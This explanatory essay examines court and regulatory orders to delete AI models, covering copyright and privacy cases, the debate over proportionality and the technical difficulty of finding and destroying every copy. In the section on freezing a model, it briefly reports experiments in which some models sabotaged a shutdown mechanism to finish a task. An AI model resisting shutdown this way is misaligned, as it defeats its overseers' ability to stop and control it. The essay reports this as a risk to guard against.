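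Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) to how the court applied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. On December 2, 2026, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case. Ross now plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear it, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026). If the justices take the case and find the use fair, the finding of infringement will be overturned and the destruction claim will fail with it.

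### Whether a model contains copies: Munich and London

Two European courts reached the question that section 503(b) raises within a week of each other. They gave opposite answers, although on different evidence.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided on November 4, 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy". Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an infringing article that Stability had imported. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could be an article, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not a copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025, Getty obtained permission to appeal on this point.

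In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The case was brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Simple prompts made the models produce the lyrics in recognisable form, and the court inferred that the models had memorised them. It held that storing a work in a model's parameters counts as reproduction even if the work exists there only as numerical probabilities. OpenAI had argued that its models store no particular training data and reflect only what they have learned from all of it. The court also refused to apply Germany's exception for text and data mining, reasoning that memorising a text goes beyond analysing it. The ruling was not final when announced, and OpenAI said that it disagreed.

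These rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics when prompted, whereas the London judge assumed that the model's weights did not contain the photographs. An English court with evidence of memorised lyrics might well have decided differently.

They have very different consequences for destruction claims, though. German copyright law lets an owner demand that an infringer destroy unlawful copies, unless destruction would be disproportionate. If the Munich reasoning stands, a German owner could demand the destruction of a model's weights, and the dispute would then be about whether that is disproportionate. GEMA itself won an injunction, information about the use of the lyrics, and a finding that OpenAI owed damages. OpenAI could try to comply with the injunction by removing the nine songs from its models or by retraining,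 while keeping the models' other capabilities.

Under the English ruling, the model is not an infringing copy, so a court cannot order it destroyed as one. English law also allows orders against equipment for making copies, but only equipment specifically designed or adapted to copy a particular work. That wording excludes a general-purpose model much more clearly than the American phrase "by means of which" does. Even if Getty had won, an order would have had limited effect because Stability had published Stable Diffusion's weights. As Samuelson points out, an order could reach only the company's own copies and its own use of the model.

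### Privacy claims in Texas

Privacy law protects people whose data is in a model, whether or not they own a copyright. In the United States, state attorneys general can use it much as the FTC uses its own powers. A Texas law forbids companies to capture people's face geometry, voiceprints and similar identifiers for commercial purposes without telling them and getting their consent. It also requires companies to destroy the identifiers within a set time and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

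Texas sued Meta under this law in February 2022 over Facebook's use of face recognition on users' photographs. The suit included a claim for deletion. Three months earlier, Facebook had announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. But it kept DeepFace, the software behind the system, which still held the "algorithmic shadow" of users' pictures.

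In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years. Because the case settled, no court had to decide whether a state's biometric law can apply to a model as well as the identifiers it was trained on. Texas got far more money than the FTC obtained in any of its deletion cases. A company that can pay that much has good reason to offer money if doing so keeps the judgment from covering its software.

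### Erasure powers in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have unlawfully processed personal data erased. National regulators can order erasure themselves and can ban a company from processing data, temporarily or permanently. These powers are separate from those in the EU AI Act. The GDPR does not mention AI models, so a regulator's power to order a model erased depends largely on whether it contains personal data.

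The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on December 17, 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator. The Board rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. It said regulators should assess, for each model, how likely it is that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, either directly from the weights or by querying the model. A model counts as anonymous only if that likelihood is insignificant, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

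The Board lists several measures a regulator can take against a company that trained a model unlawfully. The regulator can impose a fine or a temporary limit on processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. Model deletion is thus available in principle, but as a last resort, whereas it was a standard clause in the FTC's orders of 2021 to 2023.

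Under the opinion, if a company trained on personal data unlawfully but the resulting model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. Everalbum could have tried to use this rule to keep its recognition models by showing that nobody could recover a user's face from them, an argument the FTC's order denied it. The rule makes sense for a law about personal data, but it also lets a developer protect a model from erasure by preventing memorisation, which leaves the model with all its general abilities, including any dangerous ones.

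Some regulators favoured developers more than the Board did. In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, unlawful training would never make using the model unlawful, and the weights would contain no personal data for a regulator to have erased. The Board's case-by-case test is easier to defend, because models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. It also requires more work, because a regulator needs technical evidence about each model before it can order anything.

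The best-known enforcement actions from around that time did not require any model to be deleted. Three days after the Board adopted its opinion, Italy's regulator announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. In May 2025 the regulator fined Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million, and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the underlying model.

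In August 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator went to court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August, and the regulator ended the case in September after X made the commitment permanent. The commitment did not cover what Grok had already learned from the posts. In April 2025, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether X had processed the posts lawfully in training Grok, and this inquiry included the model itself.

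## Deciding whether deletion fits the wrong

European regulators and American judges would have to weigh what a company stands to lose before ordering a model deleted, but no court appears to have weighed that loss for a large model. Legal scholars offer the most detailed guidance, and they largely agree about small models trained mostly on unlawful data, but not about large models for which such data is a small fraction of the training set.

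### The case for deletion

Companies take data to use it, so a company that deletes the data but keeps the model still has much of the gain. Wilf-Townsend adds that a company can use an old model to help train the next one, for instance by generating artificial training data.

*Position* counts the company's gain as the money it saved by not licensing or creating the data, plus its head start over competitors. American courts already try to cancel head starts in trade secret cases by barring a company from using what it took. But deletion often comes too late to cancel a head start. The New York Times's suit against OpenAI had produced no ruling on fair use after nearly three years, and OpenAI has replaced its leading model several times since the suit began. Destroying a retired model takes very little from the company unless the order also covers the model's successors.

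The deterrence argument is about what a company expects before it takes the data. If lawful data would cost $100 million and regulators catch one offender in four, a $100 million fine has an expected cost of only $25 million, so breaking the law is cheaper. Obeying it becomes cheaper only if the fine exceeds $400 million, the cost of the lawful data divided by the chance of detection. *Position* calls a regime with smaller penalties a moral hazard.

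Regulators rarely know what lawful data would have cost or how many offenders they miss. Harm is just as hard to price, and American courts often decline to put a dollar value on a loss of privacy, so the victims of a proven violation may recover nothing. A regulator can order deletion without any of these figures. Wilf-Townsend notes that deletion may also help private plaintiffs establish standing, the right to bring a case, because they can point to a model that is still harming them.

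Some advocates want the threat of deletion to be out of proportion to the wrong. Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, accept that deletion is a blunt tool and defend it for that reason. They argue that if a company can lose every model built on one bad dataset, it will keep careful track of where its data comes from. They acknowledge that something as minor as an out-of-date privacy policy could contaminate a model, and that losing its main model could effectively put a company out of business.

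*Position* reaches its conclusion partly by assuming that training on copyrighted work without permission is itself an infringement. Judge Alsup held otherwise in *Bartz*, and on his view the unlawful gain from piracy is roughly what the books would have cost the company. The settlement of about $3,000 a book is many times that, so a monetary remedy alone can deter a company that has a cheap lawful alternative. The deterrence argument for deletion is stronger where no such alternative exists, as with children's voice recordings or private photographs that people would have refused to share.

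The remaining argument for deletion is that some harm continues as long as the company uses the model. The model may reveal memorised training data. Wilf-Townsend cites Google researchers who extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of such data, word for word, from ChatGPT. A model trained on private records to infer people's health or sexual orientation can also harm people who were not in those records, by making the same inferences about them. Damages for past violations do not stop these harms, and the company has no financial reason to stop unless it must also pay for further use.

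### The "no bad bytes" objection

Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this case but objects to the "in whole or in part" wording of the FTC's orders, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Under this rule, a company must delete the whole model if any of the training data was used unlawfully, however careful the company was and however little the data contributed. His example is a large language model trained on one unlawfully used blog post of 500 words. By the rule of thumb that 75 words make 100 tokens (the words and fragments of words that a language model processes), the post is about 670 tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so the post would be about one part in 20 billion of that training data.

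Wilf-Townsend argues that under such a rule, nobody could sensibly invest in large models, even ones that would do far more good than harm. The FTC would probably never destroy a model over a blog post, as Hutson and Winters might reply, but private plaintiffs have no reason to hold back. If a model is worth $10 billion and one copyright owner has a 1% chance of getting it destroyed, the company's expected loss is $100 million. The company could rationally pay nearly that much to settle a claim for which statutory damages could not exceed $150,000. Wilf-Townsend compares the result to a tax that any claimant can impose on the developer's survival.

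### Half a million books and a million faces

A larger and more deliberate violation is a better test of the objection. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that 40 million books contain about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 120,000 tokens a book. If a company pirated 500,000 books, slightly more than the *Bartz* settlement covers, and added them to a training set the size of GPT-4's reported one:

500,000 books × 120,000 tokens = 60 billion tokens

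60 billion ÷ 13 trillion ≈ 0.46% of the training set

The 13 trillion figure is unofficial and a few years old, and a larger training set would make the share even smaller. For comparison, the complete works of Shakespeare are about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of 13 trillion.

Suppose a company trains a face recogniser on a million photographs, 900,000 of which it obtained by deceiving its users. Deletion fits this case well, even if the company could easily have found other photographs. If lawful photographs are plentiful, the company loses little because it can train a replacement cheaply, and if they are scarce, it could not have built the model without the deception. Everalbum's situation was similar. It combined its users' faces with public datasets, but Wilf-Townsend infers that much of the commercial value came from the users' photos, since any competitor could have used the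 public ones.

The language model's training cost cannot be divided in the same way. Even if the books were easy to replace, deleting the model would also waste what the company had spent training on the other 99.54% of the data.

### Why share of tokens is not share of value

The 0.46% figure doesn't measure how much the books contribute to the model's value. Applying it to GPT-4's estimated training cost of $78 million would value the books at about $360,000, or 72 cents each, which is less than most of them would cost second-hand.

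Some data contributes far more to a model than its size suggests. *Position* cites Ghorbani and Zou (2019) for the claim that a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small part of its data, and suggests that edited books and professional journalism belong to that part. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) gives the clearer example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant whose developers fine-tuned GPT-4 on more than 30,000 legal questions. These questions are a tiny fraction of the text used to train the product, but they probably supply most of its value to lawyers. Lee thinks deletion could be justified if the developers had collected them illegally. The order would only need to cover the fine-tuned version, since GPT-4 existed before it.

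Data can also be worth less than its length suggests if other data could have replaced it. Lee therefore asks what the company would have built without the unlawful data. Without Shakespeare, OpenAI would still have trained GPT-4 and sold nearly the same product, so destroying the model would take away far more than the company gained from using Shakespeare.

Researchers have methods for estimating what each part of a dataset contributes. The simplest is to train the model again without that part and see how much worse it performs. This can mislead when sources overlap, because each looks dispensable while the other is still there. Ghorbani and Zou's method, Data Shapley, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It averages a source's contribution over all the orders in which the sources could have been added. Suppose a model scores as follows on some test:

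| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 50 |
| Books only | 70 |
| Web pages only | 80 |
| Both | 85 |

The books add 20 points if they come first and 5 if the model has already learned from the web pages. Their Shapley value is the average, 12.5. The web pages add 30 points if they come first and 15 if they come second, so their value is 22.5, and the two values sum to the full gain of 35 points. The books' share is therefore 36% by this method, but only 14% if the judge counts what the model would lose without them. Neither calculation uses the number of tokens.

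An expert could run this analysis on a small face recogniser and give a court a useful answer, but the full calculation is impossible for a large language model. Just 20 sources have more than a million combinations, each requiring a separately trained model, so researchers have to approximate. The methods divide up a score on a chosen test, not money, and the books would get more credit on a test of literary style than on one of programming. The judge must also decide the legal question of whether the fair comparison is with a company that had no books at all or with one that bought them.

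### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend thinks a judge can often rely on a rough estimate. The judge would first ask what the model is worth and roughly how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. Nobody can say exactly how much John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* contributes to GPT-4's value, but it is plainly not a large share. If the unlawful data accounts for most of the value, deletion is likely to be appropriate. If it doesn't, the judge should consider several other factors that might still justify deletion.

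The case for deletion is stronger when a company's violations were repeated or knowing. A company that reasonably relied on a supplier's assurances about a dataset, or that lost on an unsettled question of law, has a good argument against deletion.

Wilf-Townsend illustrates hardship by comparing a trained model to a building that extends slightly over a neighbour's land. Courts can order the owner to remove the intruding part, but if it is small, expensive to remove and the owner did not know about it, they usually make the owner pay for the strip of land instead. Courts are much less forgiving of someone who knowingly built across the boundary. A court deciding whether to order deletion also has to consider continuing harm, such as a model that keeps revealing someone's private information.

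Deletion could harm third parties by disrupting businesses that depend on the model or ending a medically useful service. It could also protect many people besides the plaintiff. A writer with a few essays in the training data has a weak case for deleting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but everyone in that position together might have a strong one. Wilf-Townsend recommends class actions for this reason.

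If an output filter or further fine-tuning would prevent the harm, a judge should prefer it to deletion. Retraining and machine unlearning are other possibilities. Wilf-Townsend concedes that these measures may work only most of the time, and that deletion may sometimes be preferable because it is easier to administer.

Under this test, the company with the million photographs would lose its model. Knowing piracy counts heavily against the company with the pirated books, but it would probably keep its model because the books are unlikely to supply most of the model's value, many people may depend on the model, and the company can pay the authors.

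In her review for Jotwell, Kaminski objects that the test brings back the valuation problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. The objection is serious for models like CoCounsel, which add a small amount of special data to a great deal of general data. It matters much less at the extremes, where Wilf-Townsend expects many commercial models to fall.

In private lawsuits, the parties can also correct a judge's mistake by bargaining. If the model is worth more to the company than its destruction is worth to the plaintiff, the company can pay the plaintiff not to enforce the order. That would be difficult with hundreds of thousands of authors, any of whom might hold out for more. A public agency can hardly accept payment to drop an order, so Wilf-Townsend advises agencies to take extra care before destroying something valuable.

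### When the wrong lies in the use

Lee's main criticism is that deletion often doesn't address the cause of the harm. According to the FTC's complaint, 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white residents were the largest group, but most of the stores that used face recognition were in areas where non-white residents were. Employees also took harsher action than the system recommended. One stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of "a white lady with blonde hair".

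Lee argues that even if the system had been perfectly accurate and unbiased, Rite Aid would still have watched non-white shoppers more closely, and its employees would still have overreacted. Deletion also did little to hurt Rite Aid, because other companies had developed the technology and Rite Aid was not in the business of building models from its customers' pictures. Lee's criticism applies more to the deletion clause than to the order as a whole, which also addressed the company's conduct directly by banning it from using face recognition for five years and requiring it to monitor similar systems and handle complaints.

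Lee thinks deleting a tool because of how it is used makes more sense when the tool has one purpose and cannot serve it lawfully. Amazon built a program to screen job applications and found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers corrected how the program treated particular terms but could not be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned it.

Deleting a general-purpose model is harder to justify. An employer might use a language model to screen applicants and find that it discriminates, while another company uses the same model to summarise emails without harming anyone. Deleting the model would stop both uses. Lee compares this with the recall of Takata's defective airbags, which covered only the cars that investigators had linked to the pattern of failure. She also doubts that a court could easily find out who would be affected, since even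 companies sometimes have to switch off a service briefly to see who complains.

Lee would match the order to the source of the harm. On the legal podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss five alternatives to deletion: injunctions, post-processing, fine-tuning, machine unlearning and training-data attribution. An injunction suits a case where people are misusing a tool. The tutoring company iTutorGroup allegedly used software that asked applicants for their date of birth and automatically rejected older ones. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law settled the case on terms that addressed age discrimination by any method. Deleting the software would have left the company free to reject the same people by hand.

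If the model itself is biased, a company can sometimes correct its predictions through post-processing, which adjusts the outputs without retraining. This can satisfy particular definitions of fairness, but these definitions often conflict, so a court would have to choose one. Fine-tuning can reduce a specific harmful behaviour without affecting unrelated uses.

These alternatives are weaker than deletion when an occasional failure would be disastrous. According to Kaminski's review, Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great. A model that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands may be such a case, but her examples of discrimination and misuse are of little use in judging it.

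### Money and limits on use

The main alternatives differ in what a judge must work out and in what happens to the model afterwards.

| Remedy | What the judge must work out | What the company can do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | The victim's loss, or a statutory amount for each violation | Keep using it, unless further use is also unlawful |
| Disgorgement of profits | How much of the profit came from the wrong | Keep using it |
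| Ongoing royalty | A fair rate and a way to count the uses that incur it | Keep using it for a fee |
| Limit on use | Which uses cause the harm and how to check for them | Keep using it for other purposes |
| Deletion | Whether losing the whole model is proportionate | Nothing |

Damages work best when the victim has lost something with a market price. The *Bartz* settlement shows they can work on a large scale. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books by the time of final approval in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Damages work badly for a person who never wanted to sell, such as a parent whose child's voice is in a training set.

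Disgorgement of profits would follow the FTC's "forfeiture" argument more closely than deletion does. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), a film studio had copied from a play, and the Supreme Court upheld an award of a fifth of the film's profits because the actors and other contributors had earned the rest. Dividing a language model's profits would be harder, but *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* points out that US copyright law puts the burden of apportioning them on the infringer. A developer that could not separate the value of the books from that of everything else could therefore have to give up profits the books did not earn. A company that is losing money may have no profits to give up, so the licence fees it avoided would be a better measure of what it owes.

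Under a royalty, a useful model stays in service and the company pays for future use. Wilf-Townsend suggests a fee each time a model produces something similar enough to the plaintiff's work. This would give the company an incentive to reduce such outputs by whatever technical means it preferred, and a court could set the fee above the market rate to strengthen it. Someone would have to decide whether a text that is 80% identical is similar enough, and the answer may depend on which 20% differs.

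Lee would go further and use training-data attribution to pay people according to how much their data contributed to an output. She expects, for example, that the Federalist Papers contribute more to a speech in the style of America's founders than to computer code. This would compensate people whose work the model learned from but did not copy. Attribution methods are still immature, though, and a small error could misdirect a lot of money when a model answers millions of questions a day.

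Limits on use can be narrow. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* proposes disabling only the affected part of a model, where possible. Some models divide their weights into "experts", only a few of which process any given piece of text, and a court could order the experts affected by unlawful data switched off. But developers usually train the experts together on the same data, so the unlawful data will rarely have affected only some of them.

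A limit on use also works only if the company controls access to the model. If it has published the weights, neither a limit on use nor a deletion order covers the copies that other people hold. Wilf-Townsend is unsure whether publication should weigh for or against deletion. Deleting the company's own copy may do little for the plaintiff, but it seems unfair for a company to escape the order because it made the harm worse by releasing the model. In such a case, damages may help the plaintiff more than any order about the model.

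## Deleting every copy and checking that it is gone

A trained model is a file, and companies copy files all the time. Engineers save checkpoints, backup software duplicates whole disks, and some customers run the model on their own machines. The company knows much more than the regulator about where these copies are, though it may not know about all of them. An order that says only "delete the model" leaves the company to decide how hard to look. The Everalbum order set deadlines and required a sworn statement, but it did not say how to search. An order could be more specific at each step:

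| Step | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Freeze use | From today, the company must not run, copy or further train the model, or train another model on its outputs, except to carry out this order. |
| List copies | Within 14 days, the company must list every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, backups, converted versions, and copies held by staff, contractors, cloud providers and customers. |
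| Trace derivatives | The list must include every model that the company made by training or merging these weights or by deliberately training on the model's outputs, and every stored dataset of those outputs. |
| Destroy | The company must make each copy it controls unrecoverable and record the date, place and method. |
| Notify | The company must send this order to everyone it supplied with a copy and use every contractual right it has to make them delete it. |
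| Certify | A senior executive and the engineer who led the search must each swear to what they searched, how they searched it and what they could not check. |

### Freezing the model and listing the copies

A company that expects to lose a model has a strong incentive to train another one on that model's outputs first, so the freeze has to cover that training too. The FTC announced the Everalbum settlement about seven months before the deadline for deleting the models, and its order did not bar the company from running them in the meantime.

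The freeze should also stop the company from erasing its access logs, which may be the only record of who copied the weights. Many companies erase such logs automatically after a few weeks or months.

Freezing takes more care if the model works as an agent with access to the company's own computers. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. These tests were artificial and do not show that such behaviour is common. But the company can easily avoid the risk by revoking the agent's passwords and digital keys instead of telling it to stop. It should also not let an agent running on the model carry out the deletion.

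Engineers can list the copies by starting from the servers that run the model and searching elsewhere for files with the same hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. But changing a single bit changes the hash, so the search misses any version that someone has compressed, encrypted or converted to another format. If the model is a large language model, engineers can also look for unusually large files. That doesn't work for a face recogniser, which may be small enough to email.

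Optimiser files are easy to miss. Engineers save them to resume training later, and they hold the running figures that training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. Some training software also stores a full-precision copy of the weights in these files, so a company that deleted the weights but kept the optimiser files could rebuild the model.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which describes a system for removing data from language models, warns that deleting entries from the system's own store does not establish their erasure from "backups, caches, checkpoints, workflow artifacts, or other copies". Likewise, deleting a model's weights from one place does not establish that every copy is gone. If a company has turned on version history in its cloud storage, deleting a file hides it but keeps the earlier versions. Staff may have copies on laptops or in personal accounts. Subsidiaries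 may also have copies, and Everalbum had a subsidiary in Canada that did research and development for it.

Some customers have the weights as well. Companies that sell face recognition often supply software that runs on the buyer's own servers or cameras, and the seller may have no technical way to delete it.

### Tracing derivative models and synthetic data

Fine-tuned and merged models contain altered versions of the original weights, and the company's training records usually show which checkpoint engineers started from. Engineers sometimes save only the changes from fine-tuning in a small file called an adapter. If a company trained an adapter on unlawful data for someone else's open-weight model, the company may need to destroy only the adapter and its copies.

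Synthetic data is text, images or labels that a model has produced for training other models. It is easy to overlook because it may contain no personal data and look like any other dataset. A company that keeps enough of the deleted model's answers can train a replacement on them.

The phrase "in whole or in part" is hardest to apply to distilled models. Suppose a company trains a face recogniser on unlawfully obtained photos, uses it to label ten million lawful ones, and then trains a second recogniser on the lawful photos and their labels. The company can argue that it used none of the unlawful photos to develop the second model. The regulator can reply that the labels carry over what the first model learned from those photos, and that exempting the second model would let the company keep its gain by doing one more training run.

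The regulator has the stronger argument about purpose, but the wording of the Everalbum order does not rule out the company's. When the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked for more specific definitions, the FTC (2021) replied that its general wording was already broad enough, but it was discussing face embeddings and updating models, not distillation. Everalbum's agreement with the FTC also bars anyone from using an outside interpretation to vary the order's terms. A regulator that wants to cover distilled models should therefore name them in the order.

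A very broad reading has no obvious limit. People post the outputs of language models online, and other developers collect them in later training sets. A company's engineers may also have used the old model to write some of the code for the new one. If "derived in part" covered all of this, one unlawful dataset could make every later model the company builds subject to deletion, which is the "no bad bytes" objection on a larger scale.

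A deletion order could reasonably be limited to models deliberately trained on the deleted model's outputs. This would cover the second face recogniser but not models that were trained on stray web text or built with ordinary programming help. Some cases would remain difficult, such as a new model trained partly on scores the old model gave to the new one's answers. A court could then ask how much of the training depended on those scores.

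### Destroying the files

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives because they spread new data across the drive and can leave old blocks intact. A company can shred drives it owns, but not the shared disks it rents from a cloud provider.

A company can make every copy of a model unreadable at once, including those on forgotten backup tapes, if all the copies are encrypted and it destroys the only key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so unencrypted copies may remain in its memory or on its local disks. Key management services also tend to impose a waiting period during which an administrator can cancel a key's destruction. An order should treat the deletion as incomplete until that period has ended and the company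 has destroyed any backup of the key.

The order also needs an exception for copies that the company must preserve as evidence. It should name the person responsible for them and bar any other use.

### Who has to obey the order

The FTC order bound Everalbum, its officers, agents and employees, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who had actual notice of the order. It also bound the company's "successors and assigns", so the company could not avoid the order by selling the business or changing its name. It changed its name to Paravision in September 2021.

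The order can bind third parties only if they have actual notice of it, so notifying them has a legal effect. A contractor who knows about the order and hides a copy for the company is probably violating it, but an independent customer who bought the model earlier and uses it for its own purposes probably isn't. Whether the company can make that customer delete the model depends on their contract, so a company that expects regulatory trouble should include a deletion clause in its contracts from the start.

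With an open-weight model, the company has no such contract to rely on. Most people who have downloaded the weights do not act on the developer's behalf, and the developer doesn't know who they are. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* that a developer who grants a standard open-source licence cannot later withdraw it. Microsoft released its language model WizardLM 2 under such a licence, then quickly deleted it because the company had not tested it for toxicity. By then people had downloaded and reshared the model, and they could lawfully keep using it.

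Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that developers could revoke in good faith to prevent serious harm. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on the notice of revocation, and users would have a reasonable time, such as 30 days, to stop using it. A court could usefully order such a revocation, and large companies would probably comply. But it would do little to stop people who intend to misuse the model, and Gagnon and colleagues doubt that a notice in the licence files would reach everyone.

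### Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an example of a popular open-weight model that its developer took down. Runway, an AI company, created this image generator in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Stanford researchers later found that the dataset behind it included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse.

In August 2024, Runway's copy disappeared from Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that users had downloaded the model there more than 6 million times in the previous month. The model was still available on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of derivatives.

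Other users soon put Stable Diffusion v1.5 back on Hugging Face. The page for one copy, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, lists September 7, 2024 as its last update. It was still up in November 2025 and showed 2.36 million beside the model, apparently the number of downloads. A second copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was online in July 2026, labeled an "archival re-upload". A third, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online in August 2026, two years after the withdrawal.

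No court had ordered this withdrawal, but an order against Runway would have achieved little more, because Runway could delete only its own copies. A regulator with power over the hosting sites could have had more copies removed, but users can still move models from one site to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Hundreds of users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face.

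Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small enough to run on a home computer, which helps explain why so many people kept copies. Fewer people would keep a model with a trillion weights, but a few copies would be enough to put it back online.

### Everalbum's compliance report

For a model that never left the company, the main evidence of deletion is usually the company's own statement. The FTC promised in a letter to the World Privacy Forum to publish Everalbum's compliance report with any trade secrets removed, and the report is on the FTC's website. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, completed the report a year after the order, and its chief executive, Doug Aley, declared under penalty of perjury on May 5, 2022 that it was true.

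The order required the company to describe "in detail" how it had complied with each provision. The company's report has one sentence on deletion, which says that the company "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data required". The report does not include those statements or say how many models the company destroyed, where they were or how anyone looked for them. Its only exhibit is a set of more than 30 forms in which individuals acknowledged receiving the order.

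The earlier statements may have contained more detail, and FTC staff could have asked for records. But the report mentions no inspection by the FTC or anyone else, so the public evidence for the deletion is Paravision's sworn statement.

In the report, Paravision stated that it had trained its current products, which replaced the deleted models, on public datasets, on images of consenting employees, and on images bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent. It also described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world. Nothing in the report suggests that it had kept an old model, but an outsider could not tell from a high ranking whether the company had retrained successfully or had kept something it should have destroyed.

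### What Clarifai's certification rests on

Clarifai is an AI company that sells face recognition. In September 2014 its chief executive emailed a founder of OkCupid to ask for users' photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid handed over nearly three million photos, with the users' demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the photos.

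The FTC alleges that OkCupid and its owner, Match, concealed the transfer for years. The agency opened its investigation after the New York Times reported on it in 2019. In May 2022 the agency had to petition a court to make Match hand over documents, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*.

The case ended with the March 2026 settlement. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but it requires no deletion, and Clarifai is not a party to it. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

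In two separate statements in April, Clarifai said it had deleted the photos and the models. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data. Reuters saw a document to that effect. On April 16, according to the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, the company told the office that it had also deleted any models "trained on the data" and had never shared the photos with anyone else. Clarifai did not answer questions from Reuters about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

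The public evidence that the models are gone is an assurance from Clarifai, passed on by a politician's office. Neither Reuters nor The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) mentions an independent check. The Next Web adds that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive through licensing or in derivative models. This gap is serious because Clarifai had the photos for more than eleven years, long enough to build several generations of models. A model distilled from an early one might not count as "trained on the data".

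Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime even if the statement is unsworn, which gives the April 7 certificate some weight. It is less clear whether the same law covers the only public statement about the models, which was a reply to one member of Congress.

### How much a clean audit is worth

No test can prove that every copy of a model is gone, because an inspector would have to search every place where one could be, including drives in private homes and servers abroad.

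Most technical research on verifying deletion is about whether a model the company still has reflects certain data, not whether every copy of a model is gone. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes methods that compare such a model with one that was never trained on the data. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) points out that the result depends on what the auditor can access. A regulator may have the versions from before and after the change, while an ordinary user can only send requests to the current one.

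Cryptography can strengthen these checks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) discusses how a company could prove, without revealing a model's weights, that it has removed data from the model. In one such system, people would have to check every later update to make sure the company had not put their data back. Even a perfect proof about one file cannot show whether the company has another file that the auditor doesn't know about.

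An audit can still make a hidden copy less likely. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has one, and an auditor's search would find half of such copies. Out of 1,000 companies like this, 100 would have a hidden copy and the auditor would catch 50 of them. The other 50 would pass, along with the 900 companies that had nothing to find:

50 ÷ (50 + 900) ≈ 5.3%

A clean audit therefore lowers the chance of a hidden copy from 10% to 5.3%. If the search would find only a tenth of hidden copies, 90 of the 100 companies would pass:

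90 ÷ (90 + 900) ≈ 9.1%

In that case the regulator has learned very little from the audit. To reduce the chance that a copy remains to 1%, the audit would have to find about 91% of hidden copies.

The result also depends on how likely a hidden copy seemed before the audit. If a regulator suspects a 50% chance, perhaps because the model is worth billions of dollars or the company has lied before, the chance is still 33% after an audit that would catch half of hidden copies finds nothing. A second audit that searches differently and independently catches half of what the first one missed would lower the 5.3% to 2.7%, but one that searches the same servers by the same method would hardly change it.

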